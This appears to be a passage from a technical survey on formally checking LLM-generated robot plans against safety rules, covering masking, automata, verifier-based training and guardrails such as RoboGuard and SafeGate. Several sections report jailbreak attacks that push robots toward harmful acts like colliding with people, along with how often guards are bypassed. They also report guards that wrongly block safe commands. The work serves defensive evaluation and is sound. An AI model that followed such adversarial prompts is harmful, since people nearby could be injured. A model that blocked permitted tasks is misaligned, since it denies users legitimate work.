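The comparison with Safety Chip is less direct because SELP's planner had been trained on thousands of similar tasks and GPT-4 had not. Wu and colleagues also tested versions of SELP with one part removed and a version trained only on the other kind of task.

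| Version of SELP | Safe drone plans | Safe tabletop plans |
|---|---|---|
| without masking | 80.8% | 69.6% |
| without fine-tuning the planner | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| planner trained on the other kind of task | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| complete | 95.2% | 93.6% |

Without fine-tuning, SELP did worse than Safety Chip on the drone tasks and better on the tabletop tasks, so masking alone is not clearly better than re-prompting a stronger model. But masking greatly improved the results of a weak model, Llama2-7b, which with neither masking nor fine-tuning produced safe plans for only 5.2% of the drone tasks and 3.0% of the tabletop tasks.

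On the drone tasks, safe plans took slightly longer with the mask, averaging 582 time steps compared with 541 without it.

### Why some of SELP's plans are still unsafe

SELP failed on 4.8% of the drone tasks and 6.4% of the tabletop tasks, even though the mask is meant to keep every plan safe by forcing it to satisfy its formula. Some of these failures occurred because instructions were translated into the wrong formulas.

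| | Drone | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a safe plan | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Wrong translations | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Difference | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |

If both measurements come from the same tasks, translation errors account for at most 2.0 of the 4.8 points on the drone tasks. They may account for less, because a plan made for a wrong formula can satisfy the right one by chance. Timeouts account for little of the rest, because SELP completed the navigation in every drone task and left only 0.6% of the tabletop tasks incomplete.

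Another possible cause is a plan that stops too soon. The published algorithm checks after each action whether an accepting state is still reachable, which doesn't guarantee that the plan ends in one. For example, one drone rule requires the next stop after the black room to be the cyan or the white room. If the model ends its plan in the black room, every action has passed the check but the plan breaks the rule. A mask on the "stop" token, like Safety Chip's check on "done", would prevent this. Wu and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, so this explanation is a guess.

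SELP's drone example also shows how easily missing parentheses can weaken a formula. The figure gives the green-room rule as `G green_room → (…)`. By the usual conventions, `G` applies only to `green_room`, so the rule would restrict only a drone that never leaves the green room. This is probably shorthand, but if SELP had used the formula as written, the mask would have allowed GPT-4's third step.

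### A permitted step can still be a poor one

A mask may leave the model with an action from which it rarely finds a good way to finish. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, replace the yes-or-no check with a probability:

P(next step | rules kept) ∝ P(next step) · P(rules kept | next step)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A plain mask uses only one fact about the last factor, which is whether it equals zero.

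Suppose the model in the landmark example would keep all the rules in 10% of its continuations after B and 90% after D. The products are 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019 for B and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 for D. D now has 65% of their combined probability, up from 17% with the plain mask.

Computing the exact probability would require summing over every possible continuation. Meta-Ctrl approximates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model trained on the language model's output. A version that needs less computation treats all continuations as equally likely.

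The size of the automaton was another obstacle. A single automaton that covered both the spelling of each action and the rules about actions would have had 350 million states for a typical household task, and the calculation would have needed 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use two automata instead. One reads tokens and enforces the format, while the other reads whole actions and enforces their order, their preconditions and the goal. Together they have about 57,000 states, and the calculation needs 1.6 gigabytes.

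They tested several versions with Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, on 342 tasks in the simulated household VirtualHome. The versions in the last four rows of the table use the same rules.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3% |
| Mask for the format only | 1.4% |
| Search of the automaton without a language model | 83.8% |
| Yes-or-no mask | 81.7% |
| Look-ahead, all continuations equally likely | 90.7% |
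| Look-ahead with the trained statistical model | 90.4% |

With the format mask, 97.3% of the plans ran without an error, but the model tended to write the shortest valid plan, which achieved nothing. The yes-or-no mask did no better than a search without a language model. Looking ahead added nine percentage points.

The gain depends on the task. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues asked for a list of subgoals in the same household, the automaton allowed few choices, and the yes-or-no mask did about as well as either kind of look-ahead. On subgoal tasks from a harder benchmark, BEHAVIOR, the search without a language model reached 52%, while the versions with one reached 36% to 41%.

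The trained statistical model can also conflict with the rules. Llama never produced "sleep" or "plug in" in about 100 million sampled tokens, so the statistical model assigns these actions almost no probability, even in tasks that require them.

### Looking ahead in the building

When a program adds "Goto B_landmark" to a plan, the new text and the automaton's next state are fully predictable, but the result of actually flying a drone to landmark B also depends on the wind, the doors and the battery. The automaton may still contain a path that the robot can't follow, as with the hospital's broken disinfection station.

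Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call this situation a safe dead end. The action breaks no rule, but afterwards the robot's policy has no chance of finishing the task safely. They study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movement commands. Their ideal score for an action has nearly the same form as Meta-Ctrl's formula. The simplest version of the score multiplies the model's preference for the action by the probability of finishing the task safely afterwards. That probability accounts for the robot's later choices and how its surroundings may respond.

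A robot can't compute this probability exactly while it is working, so the system VICS-G estimates it from the current observation and the history. It does this for only a few candidate actions, and only when an alarm indicates trouble. Across six simulated settings, VICS-G lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's.

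In one test the robot had to find an apple. The unmodified policy failed with a safety cost of 23. A decoder that considered only the safety of the next movement ended the attempt early with a cost of 3. VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11. Nguyen and colleagues' method reduces the risk of violations but cannot rule them out. If the alarm misses a dead end, the robot carries out the action unchanged.

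A different remedy is to check each action again once the robot knows its route. In Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues' *EvoPlan* (2026), navigation software turns every action of an approved plan into waypoints on the current map. A program checks the waypoints against an STL formula for quantities such as speed and distance from people. If the waypoints violate the formula, the robot doesn't start the action, and the planner replans from the robot's current position.

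### Masking actions the robot cannot perform

SELP's mask enforces the user's rules. A mask can also remove actions that are physically impossible, such as putting a plate into a closed dishwasher. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, build such masks from a model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. The model lists three things for each action *a*: the facts that must hold beforehand, pre(a); the facts it makes true, add(a); and the facts it makes false, del(a). If *s* is the set of facts that are currently true, the robot can perform *a* when

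pre(a) ⊆ s,

and the new set of facts is

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

At every token, the program allows only text that can still become the name of a possible action. Suppose the robot is holding a plate in front of a closed dishwasher, and the model has written "put plate". It may continue with "on table" but not with "in dishwasher". After the model writes the action "open dishwasher", the program records that the dishwasher is open and allows either ending.

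This mask would not stop a hospital robot from entering the operating room, because driving in is possible. But a hospital could add its rules to the model as preconditions. If entering the ward requires `disinfected`, the mask enforces the disinfection rule. A rule about the past needs an extra fact. To keep the robot out of the kitchen after it visits the isolation room, the hospital could make `kitchen_allowed` a precondition of entering the kitchen and delete that fact when the robot enters the isolation room.

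Albinhassan and colleagues combine the mask with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations in the PDDL model and estimates how close each comes to the goal. They tested both parts with Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in two simulated households, VirtualHome and ALFWorld.

| Method | VirtualHome tasks completed | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mask nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
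| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, either part was enough. ALFWorld plans had up to 30, and the model could perform one possible action after another without getting closer to its goal. These tests measured whether the robot reached its goal and included no separate safety rules.

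Albinhassan and colleagues guarantee that a robot can carry out every plan their system writes, provided that the PDDL model is correct and the system identifies the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures came from objects or relations that the vision model missed or confused.

### Training a planner with a verifier

A verifier can also help train the planner, as in Yang, Ward and colleagues' work on robot programs. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains models of 4 to 14 billion parameters that can run on a robot's own computer. A formal verifier selects the training examples and later grades the model's attempts.

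A model learns little about a rule from a plan that would have been the same without it. SLoSa therefore looks for tasks in which the rule makes a difference:

1. A conventional planning program solves a task without any safety rule.
2. The system adds a rule that this plan breaks. If the plan tightens nut 2 first, for example, the rule might require nut 1 to come first.
3. The planning program solves the task again under the rule.
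4. The system keeps the example only if the verifier accepts the old plan without the rule, rejects it with the rule, and accepts the new plan.

To test this selection, Xu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of equal size and gave each trained version 200 test problems. The version trained on plans without rules reached the goal in 35 problems and broke a rule in 28 of those. When the rule made a difference in half of the training examples, 112 plans reached the goal and 6 of them broke a rule. When it made a difference in all of the examples, 119 plans reached the goal and 1 of them broke a rule.

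The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four plans for each task, and the verifier's verdict determines a reward for each:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verifier cannot parse the plan | −1 |
| An action's precondition does not hold | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| The plan breaks a safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| The plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Success | 1 |

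Within each range, the reward depends on progress. If the shortest solution has *d* actions from the start and *d′* actions from the point of failure, progress is (d − d′) / (d + d′), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A linear formula maps progress, which lies between −1 and 1, onto the range of rewards. For example, if *d* is 6 and the plan breaks a rule when the robot is 2 actions from the goal, progress is 4/8 = 0.5. The range for this failure is −0.6 to −0.4, so the reward is −0.6 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 1)/2 = −0.45.

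Training then makes a plan more likely if its reward is above the average of its group of four, even if the plan is unsafe. For example, if three plans fail on preconditions and get rewards of −0.8 each, and the fourth breaks a safety rule and gets −0.45, the fourth is above average and becomes more likely.

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier system from the same group, ranks these two failures in the opposite order. It argues that a failed precondition is a local mistake and need not be dangerous, whereas a safety violation breaks an explicit rule. SLoSa follows the verifier's order, because the verifier needs a complete execution before it can judge a plan's safety.

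Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 prompts about stacking blocks, ferrying cars, moving objects with grippers and tightening nuts:

| Model | Success | Precondition failures | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted directly | 26.5% | 73.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted directly | 31.0% | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after SLoSa training | 70.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
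| Llama-8B after SLoSa training | 74.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after SLoSa training | 76.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

The small models all scored 0% before training. The two large models scored low mainly because their plans included actions that were impossible at that point. Xu and colleagues ran every model without intermediate reasoning, so the table doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5 would plan if they could work through the problem first.

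SafeGen-LLM's version of Qwen3-14B succeeded on 95.5% of 200 problems from the same four domains and broke a rule in 0.5%. The test problems were different and the training set was larger, so the higher score doesn't show that its ranking of failures is better. When Fan and colleagues described the problems in ordinary English instead of PDDL, the only format used in training, success fell to 84.0% and rule violations rose to 4.0%.

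### Trained to obey or prevented from disobeying

Training makes forbidden plans less likely, but the model can still write them. The trained Qwen3-14B in SLoSa produced 155 executable plans in 200 tests, and none broke a rule. That result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. At a rate of 1.9%, a robot that carried out 100 such plans a day would break a rule almost twice a day on average.

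A correctly built mask prevents every violation that its formula and labels cover. It is also easier to update than a trained planner. If the hospital closes a corridor, a program can build a new automaton, whereas a trained planner has to read the new rule in its prompt and apply it correctly. SafeGen-LLM's tests of generalisation provide limited evidence that a planner would apply a new rule correctly, because they used new problems from the same four domains as the training data.

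Training is still useful alongside a check, because a better planner needs fewer corrections. Fan and colleagues connected Qwen3-14B to SafePilot, a system that sends the model the errors the verifier finds and prompts it for a new plan. The untrained model solved 25.0% of the problems with an average of 4.13 attempts, while the trained model solved 97.5% with an average of 1.16.

Xu and colleagues used the same arrangement with a real robot arm that stacked blocks. In 30 trials with the trained Qwen3-4B, the verifier accepted 19 plans, and the arm did not move in the other 11 trials. The arm completed 14 of the accepted plans. In the other five, it placed a block too imprecisely or could not reach the top of the stack.

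## How can a general rule such as "do not harm people" be checked in a new place?

The rules in the experiments so far referred to things the robot could look up, such as a hallway, a landmark or a nut, but "do not harm people" refers to no particular room or object. Before an automaton can check a plan against this rule, someone has to work out what it forbids in this building at this moment. The answer changes whenever a patient walks into another room, and no hospital can have an engineer rewrite the formulas each time. RoboGuard, the system described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a second language model to work out what the rule forbids.

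### A second model writes the formulas

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a list of rules in English and a list of the robot's functions, such as `goto(destination)`. The published experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works as follows:

1. The robot's mapping software maintains a graph of the surroundings. Its nodes are regions the robot can drive to and objects, which include people. An edge between two regions means that the robot can drive from one to the other. An edge between an object and a region means that the robot can reach the object from there.
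2. The second language model receives the rules, the functions and the current graph. It reasons step by step about what each rule means for this graph and writes a formula for it.
3. A program joins the formulas with "and" into a single safety formula, φ_safe.
4. An automaton built from φ_safe checks the plan that the first language model, the planner, has proposed.

The second model never receives the user's request, so an adversarial prompt, worded to get around the planner's training to refuse, reaches only the planner. The prompt may produce a harmful plan, but the automaton then checks that plan, and the prompt's wording can't change which plans the automaton accepts. Adversarial text could reach the second model only through the map, for example if the mapping software copied the text of a sign into an object's label.

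A drawback of the separation is that the second model has no information about why the robot is being sent somewhere. It therefore has to write the same formulas whether a nurse is sending medicine to a patient or someone wants the robot to run the patient over.

### Two plans on a small map

Suppose the robot is at the entrance of a clinic it has never visited. The entrance leads to a corridor, which leads to an office and to room 4. The only way into the store is through room 4, where there is a person. The robot has one function, `goto`.

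In RoboGuard, each atomic proposition combines a function with something on the map, so this clinic has five propositions: `goto(entrance)`, `goto(corridor)`, `goto(office)`, `goto(room_4)` and `goto(store)`. The second model might translate "do not harm people" into `G ¬goto(room_4)`.

One user asks for an inspection of the office. Another uses an adversarial prompt to make the robot drive into the person. The algorithm that Ravichandran and colleagues publish handles both plans in the same way:

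1. It writes the proposed plan as a formula, φ_proposed, and turns that into a sequence of sets *w₁*, *w₂*, …, one for each action.
2. It builds a Büchi automaton from φ_safe and starts in the initial state *q*.
3. It reads the sets in order and replaces *q* with the next state, δ(q, wᵢ), each time.
4. If the last state is accepting, it returns φ_proposed. Otherwise it returns φ_safe.

| | Office plan | State | Collision plan | State |
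|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | intact | | intact |
| First action | `goto(corridor)` | intact | `goto(corridor)` | intact |
| Second action | `goto(office)` | intact | `goto(room_4)` | violated |
| Returned | the proposed plan | | φ_safe | |

The formulas can change during a task. In one robot trial, an adversarial prompt told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so the second model wrote no restrictions and the robot was free to explore. After the mapping software added a person, the second model wrote a formula that kept the robot from driving to the person's location.

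Because these propositions describe commands and not positions, the plan `goto(store)` passes the check even though the robot has to drive through room 4. The check catches this only if the second model traces the route on the graph and bans the store too. *GARV* (2026) uses a program to expand each action into a sequence of events on the map's graph, which a monitor then checks, so the drive through room 4 appears in the trace.

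### All or nothing

Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard follows the proposed plan as far as the safety formulas allow, but their algorithm is cruder and discards the whole plan if one action is unsafe. For example, it would discard a plan of six harmless inspections followed by a visit to room 4, even though deleting the visit would make the plan safe.

The mismatch probably arises because RoboGuard adapts minimum-violation planning, a method that handles many rules of different priority and gives up the least important ones first. RoboGuard supplies only two items, the safety formula and the plan. A plan written as a single formula is either satisfied or not, so RoboGuard keeps all of it or none of it, rather than following it "as far as possible". If each inspection had its own formula, the original method could keep all six.

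The algorithm also returns a formula rather than the actions the robot needs. Another program has to find a plan that satisfies `G ¬goto(room_4)`, and the robot can satisfy it by standing still at the entrance. That is a fine response to a request to hurt someone, but a poor one for a nurse whose seventh errand was to bring the person in room 4 a glass of water.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) presents RuleGraph, a system that derives specific rules from general principles, the state of the surroundings and the robot's skills. It then plans only for a goal built from the legitimate parts of the instruction, so the robot can still do the harmless part of a request. However, RuleGraph uses language models for the checking, so its verdicts are less reliable than an automaton's.

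### "Never" in a plan that ends

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that their algorithm always provides a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. "Safe" here means only that the plan satisfies φ_safe, and Li and colleagues note the same limit for formal checks in general. In their proof, Ravichandran and colleagues state that both formulas are finite by definition and therefore co-safe.

On infinite traces, the most typical formula RoboGuard produces, `G ¬goto(room_4)`, is a safety property and not a co-safe one, because a robot that has stayed out of room 4 for an hour can still drive there a minute later.

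The argument holds if the formulas are read on finite traces. "Never" then means "at no point in this plan", so we can tell whether a plan satisfies the formula once we reach its last action. The ban on room 4 also passes the test by De Giacomo and colleagues for when the infinite reading can replace the finite one, because a finished plan issues no more commands. The error in the proof therefore doesn't affect the result for bans like this one.

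It can matter for other formulas, because the algorithm still uses a Büchi automaton. Whether such an automaton accepts a run depends only on the states the run visits infinitely often, so it makes no difference whether a state that every run leaves for good is marked as accepting. But RoboGuard's algorithm checks only the state in which the plan stops. For example, `X goto(office)` requires the second action to be a trip to the office. A plan with one action stops in a state that every infinite run leaves for good, so the verdict depends on how the software marked that state. An automaton built for finite traces would always reject the plan.

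The finite reading also covers only one plan at a time. The planner revises its plan as the map grows, but the algorithm starts every check from the initial state. When it checks a new plan that leads to the kitchen, it would not account for the robot having already been in the isolation room. To include that history, a new automaton would have to read all the actions taken so far before it reads the new plan. Carrying over the old automaton's state is not enough, because the second model may have written new formulas in the meantime.

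### Tests against hostile users

Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the formulas. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, entering a hazardous area or colliding with a person, and worded the request for each in ten ways. They ran each of the 70 requests on randomised maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area, which gave 210 evaluations per type of attack. They also gave the robot ten safe tasks, such as finding an object.

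| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, weaker adversarial prompts | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, stronger adversarial prompts | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, adapted to the guarded robot | | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the guard's formulas | | 3.8% |
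| The same, with access to both | | 5.2% |

The planner refused nearly every plain request by itself, so the guard matters mainly against adversarial prompts. Attackers who knew the guard's internal state did only a little better. They could look for gaps in the formulas, but they couldn't reach the model that wrote the formulas.

The remaining failures came from formulas that the second model missed or got wrong. It had trouble with rules about order and time, and with objects whose danger depends on how they are used, such as hammers.

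Step-by-step reasoning made attacks much less likely to succeed. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the normal system, compared with 12.8% against a version whose second model wrote the formulas without reasoning step by step first. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 0.5 doubled the success rate against the version without reasoning to 25.7%, while the rate against the normal system stayed at 4.3%.

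Each check took one call to the language model and about 4,300 tokens. Preparing an adaptive attack took 15 calls and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues present this difference as an advantage of RoboGuard. But every plan needs a new check, while an attacker can reuse a prompt that works.

The ten safe tasks are the weaker half of the evidence, because a guard that banned the robot from every occupied room could have passed them all. The tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, and none is described as requiring the robot to approach a person.

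Outside tests of RoboGuard have been less favourable. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), attacks bypassed it in 82.05% of cases and led to the harmful outcome in 23.85%. Safe tasks took 2.77 times as long with RoboGuard as without a guard.

### What 35 robot trials can show

Ravichandran and colleagues also mounted the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot that built its map as it drove. They worded each of the seven harmful behaviours in five ways, giving 35 requests. With adversarial prompts, the unguarded robot complied with all 35 and the guarded robot with none. The guarded robot also completed all ten safe tasks.

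If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no success in 35 trials is (1 − p)³⁵.

| True success rate of attacks | Chance that all 35 fail |
|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in simulation | 44% |
| 5.2%, as with full access in simulation | 15% |
| 8.2% | 5% |

The 35 trials on the robot rule out success rates above about 8.2% at the 95% confidence level. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result on the robot to the harder scenes they could create in simulation. They may be right, but the same 2.3% rate would produce no successes in 35 trials almost half the time.

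The trials were not independent either, because five wordings of one behaviour probably tend to fail or succeed together. If they always did, there would be only seven separate trials, and the upper limit would be 35%. By the same calculation, a guard that refused none of ten safe tasks could still wrongly block up to 26% of such tasks.

### Rules from what the robot has seen

RoboGuard needs an accurate map before it can write any rules. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, present a follow-up called CORE that needs only a camera, depth measurements and the robot's own record of its movement. CORE doesn't use temporal logic. It decides where the robot may be, and not in what order it may do things:

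1. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, looks at the camera image and names safe and unsafe areas with four operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. A wet-floor sign gives AROUND(wet_floor_sign), and a row of traffic cones makes the space BETWEEN them unsafe.
2. A second vision program finds the named objects in the image. The depth measurements then place the safe and unsafe points on a floor grid.
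3. For each cell of the grid, the system divides the number of safe points by the number of all points. In the experiments, a cell counted as safe if the result was at least 0.5.
4. A controller changes the robot's speed and direction as little as possible while keeping it inside the safe cells.

The experiments with CORE provide the best evidence that such rules have to come from the scene. In 60 simulated runs in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, half the tasks steered the robot towards a violation. CORE prevented 93.3% of those violations. When a language model wrote the rules before the robot saw the place, the same controller prevented 16.6%. Those rules covered little besides obvious hazard signs.

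The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds per image. A robot that moves at half a metre per second travels about two metres in that time. In the two simulated failures caused by missing rules, the correct rule arrived too late. On a real robot dog, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. One failure came from an overcautious rule. In the other three, the system missed an object or put the unsafe area in the wrong place.

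A camera also shows only what is in front of the robot. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, describe a robot that waters a plant beside a power strip. The robot saw the strip earlier, but it is outside the current image. Their system, SafeMem, stores in a graph every object the robot has seen, and a language model checks each proposed action against the whole graph. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 21% without the graph to 59% with it.

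SafeMem provides no guarantee, because a language model does the checking. A setting also lets the planner ignore some warnings at random, which prevents an endless loop of warnings and new plans. *RoboSafe* (2025) is closer to a formal check. It has a vision-language model write safety conditions as small Python programs, which the Python interpreter runs before each action. The verdict on each condition is then exact, but the model still chooses the conditions.

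### Screening the request

A plan to carry hot water to a bedside table may break no rule about places on the map and still be dangerous, depending on who is in the bed. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with the command. A language model extracts the action, people, objects and place, then examines them in three layers. The first covers laws and social norms, and the second covers the organisation's policies. The third covers the people involved, including their allergies and abilities, so "Pass the cup of hot water to the two-year-old child" should fail there. A command that fails any layer goes back to the user.

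For commands that pass, the model writes invariants that must hold throughout the task and conditions that must hold before and after each action. It uses them to guide and then check the robot's code. SafePlan states all this in logical notation, but the notation is part of a prompt. No solver or automaton evaluates it, so the same command can get different verdicts. The rules also permit anything that no layer forbids, so a hazard the model overlooks gets through.

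Obi and colleagues tested the screening on 494 unsafe and 127 safe commands, and compared it with an ordinary prompt for the same model:

| Model | Unsafe accepted: ordinary prompt | SafePlan | Safe accepted: ordinary prompt | SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.3% | 7.1% | 100% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 6.3% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.8% | 7.7% | 100% | 57.5% |

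SafePlan blocked most unsafe commands, but it also blocked 29% to 43% of the safe ones. Its results were worse on assistive tasks, which matter most for a hospital. Gemini 1.5 Pro with SafePlan accepted 28.9% of the unsafe assistive tasks.

The same group's next system, SafeGate, takes the decision away from the language model. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe the screening in three steps:

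1. A language model looks for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in what is known about the person. At each of these levels it considers physical harm, psychological harm, limits of the robot, and dangers that the finished task leaves behind. It also lists missing information.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template from a library that people have written. A template contains the conditions that prevent the hazard.
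3. A program applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to the user if important information is missing, if no template fits a hazard, or if the model is unsure about a critical one. Otherwise it authorises the command.

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to bring tea to the patient in bed 3. If the system has no information about the patient's condition, the program should defer, and the robot asks. Once the nurse has answered, the templates might supply a contract like this one:

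| Part of the contract | When it applies | Example | In LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | at every position | The lid is closed while the robot carries the tea. | `G (carrying → lid_closed)` |
| Guard | just before a certain action | The patient is awake before the robot hands over the cup. | `G (X handover → awake)` |
| Abort condition | must never come true | Someone is in the way of the moving arm. | `G ¬arm_blocked` |

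A program computes the states that the plan would produce and checks the contract in each one. If repeated repairs fail, the system rejects the command. During execution, a monitor checks the contract again before and after each action, and any violation stops the robot for the rest of the task. Like the hospital's first three rules, the contract does not require the robot to deliver anything.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four other methods on 230 commands. Of these, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe, and most of the rest were ambiguous commands for which the right response was to ask for clarification.

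| Method | Safe accepted | Unsafe accepted | Asked when the command was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate with GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | cannot ask |

SafeGate's advantage over a prompted model is that it rarely held up safe commands, but it asked about fewer than a third of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o accepted none of the unsafe commands in this test, though it had accepted 74.3% of them with an ordinary prompt in the SafePlan test. The commands and prompts differed between the two tests, but in this one GPT-4o could also ask for more information, which may account for much of the change.

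The figures for SELP and RoboGuard need more caution. SELP enforces rules that the user supplies and was not designed to judge whether a command is a good idea. RoboGuard checks plans, so its 39% does not contradict the 2.3% from its own tests, which counted harmful plans that the robot carried out. SafeGate's developers also created the benchmark and wrote the first templates. Still, RoboGuard refused 21 of the 83 safe commands, and the results on its own ten safe tasks had not suggested that it would.

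In another test, with 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, SafeGate stopped all 30. RoboGuard authorised 28, including every task in which important information was missing and every task that was harmless to perform but left a danger behind. The test included no safe tasks, so a gate that refused every command would have matched SafeGate's score.

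## What happens when the rules conflict with the task or with each other?

SafeGate rejects commands that look dangerous. A robot may also have to reject a harmless command if no plan can carry it out without breaking a rule. To respond sensibly, the system first has to find out whether the problem comes from the rules, the building, the request or a change during the task.

### Four kinds of conflict

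Suppose the hospital has this floor plan, and the robot starts in the pharmacy:

```
pharmacy ──┐               ┌── ward
           ├── corridor ───┤
station ───┘               └── operating room ── laboratory
```

The station is the disinfection station, and each room's proposition is true while the robot is in that room.

| Conflict | Formulas | Why no plan works |
|---|---|---|
| The rules contradict each other | `G ¬station`, `(¬ward) W station`, `F ward` | The robot must visit the ward, must go to the station first, and may never go to the station. |
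| The rules don't fit the building | `G ¬operating_room`, `F laboratory` | The only way to the laboratory leads through the operating room. |
| The rules forbid the task | rule `G ¬operating_room`, task `F operating_room` | A user wants the robot to fetch a tray from the operating room. |
| The rules become impossible during the task | `(¬ward) W station`, `G (medicine_taken → F medicine_delivered)` | The station door jams after the robot has picked up medicine for the ward. |

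A satisfiability test finds the contradiction in the first row. A program builds an automaton from all the rules and looks for a path from the initial state to an accepting state. It finds none, so no trace satisfies these rules in any hospital.

The rules in the second row pass that test. A trace in which the robot is simply in the laboratory satisfies both, because the formulas contain no information about doors. To find the problem, the program has to combine the automaton with the map and search the product. The search reaches the corridor, the ward and the station but never an accepting state, so the product is called empty.

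In the third row, the rule and the task can each be satisfied alone. The satisfiability test finds the conflict once the program adds the task to the rules. This works only because the rule and the task use the same proposition. If the translator had written the task as `F tray_taken`, the formulas would be consistent, because neither specifies where the tray is. Only searching the product would then reveal the conflict.

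The plan in the fourth row passed every test before the robot set off. The program has to update the map and search again from the robot's current room and the automaton's current state. If it restarted from the initial state and checked only the rules, it would ignore the medicine the robot has already taken and report no problem, because a robot that never takes any medicine breaks neither rule.

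These searches assume that doors and people behave predictably. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, also consider surroundings that can get in the robot's way. They call a specification unsatisfiable if the robot fails whatever its surroundings do, and unrealisable if at least one permitted behaviour of the surroundings can make the robot fail. Their formulas include the robot's possible movements, so "unsatisfiable" covers both of the first two rows.

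In one example, a robot has to get from one end of a hallway to the other but must not enter region r5 while it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can drive around the first four rooms forever without breaking a rule or reaching the goal. This is called livelock, as opposed to deadlock, in which the robot has no permitted next move.

An unrealisable task may still succeed on most days, because people usually move out of the way. The hallway task becomes realisable if the designer adds the assumption `G F ¬person`, which means that the robot repeatedly finds the way clear, and if the robot can cross r5 in one step.

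### Which rules clash?

Staff at a hospital with forty rules need more than a message that the rules are inconsistent. They need a minimal core, a set of clashing rules that stops clashing if any one of them is removed. A simple way to find one is to have a program remove the rules one at a time and test the remaining rules after each removal. If they still clash, the program leaves the removed rule out for good; otherwise it puts the rule back. This takes *n* tests for *n* rules.

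Suppose the hospital has these five rules:

1. `G ¬station`: the station is closed.
2. `(¬ward) W station`: visit the station before the ward.
3. `F ward`: visit the ward on every round.
4. `G ¬operating_room`: never enter the operating room.
5. `G ¬ward`: the ward is in quarantine.

If the program tries removing rule 1 first and rule 5 last, it ends up with rules 3 and 5. In the opposite order, it ends up with rules 1, 2 and 3. Both sets are minimal, although one is larger. Raman and Kress-Gazit knew of no practical algorithm that finds the smallest core, so they compute minimal ones, partly by repeating the test in this way.

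One core may not cover every conflict. If the staff lift the quarantine after the first explanation, the robot still can't visit the ward, and they get a second explanation about the closed station. Cancelling the ward round would resolve both conflicts.

The hallway task shows why minimal cores help. It included a rule that the camera must always be on, which had nothing to do with the failure. An earlier method identified the unreachable goal but attributed the failure to all the safety rules together, including the camera rule, which a minimal core leaves out.

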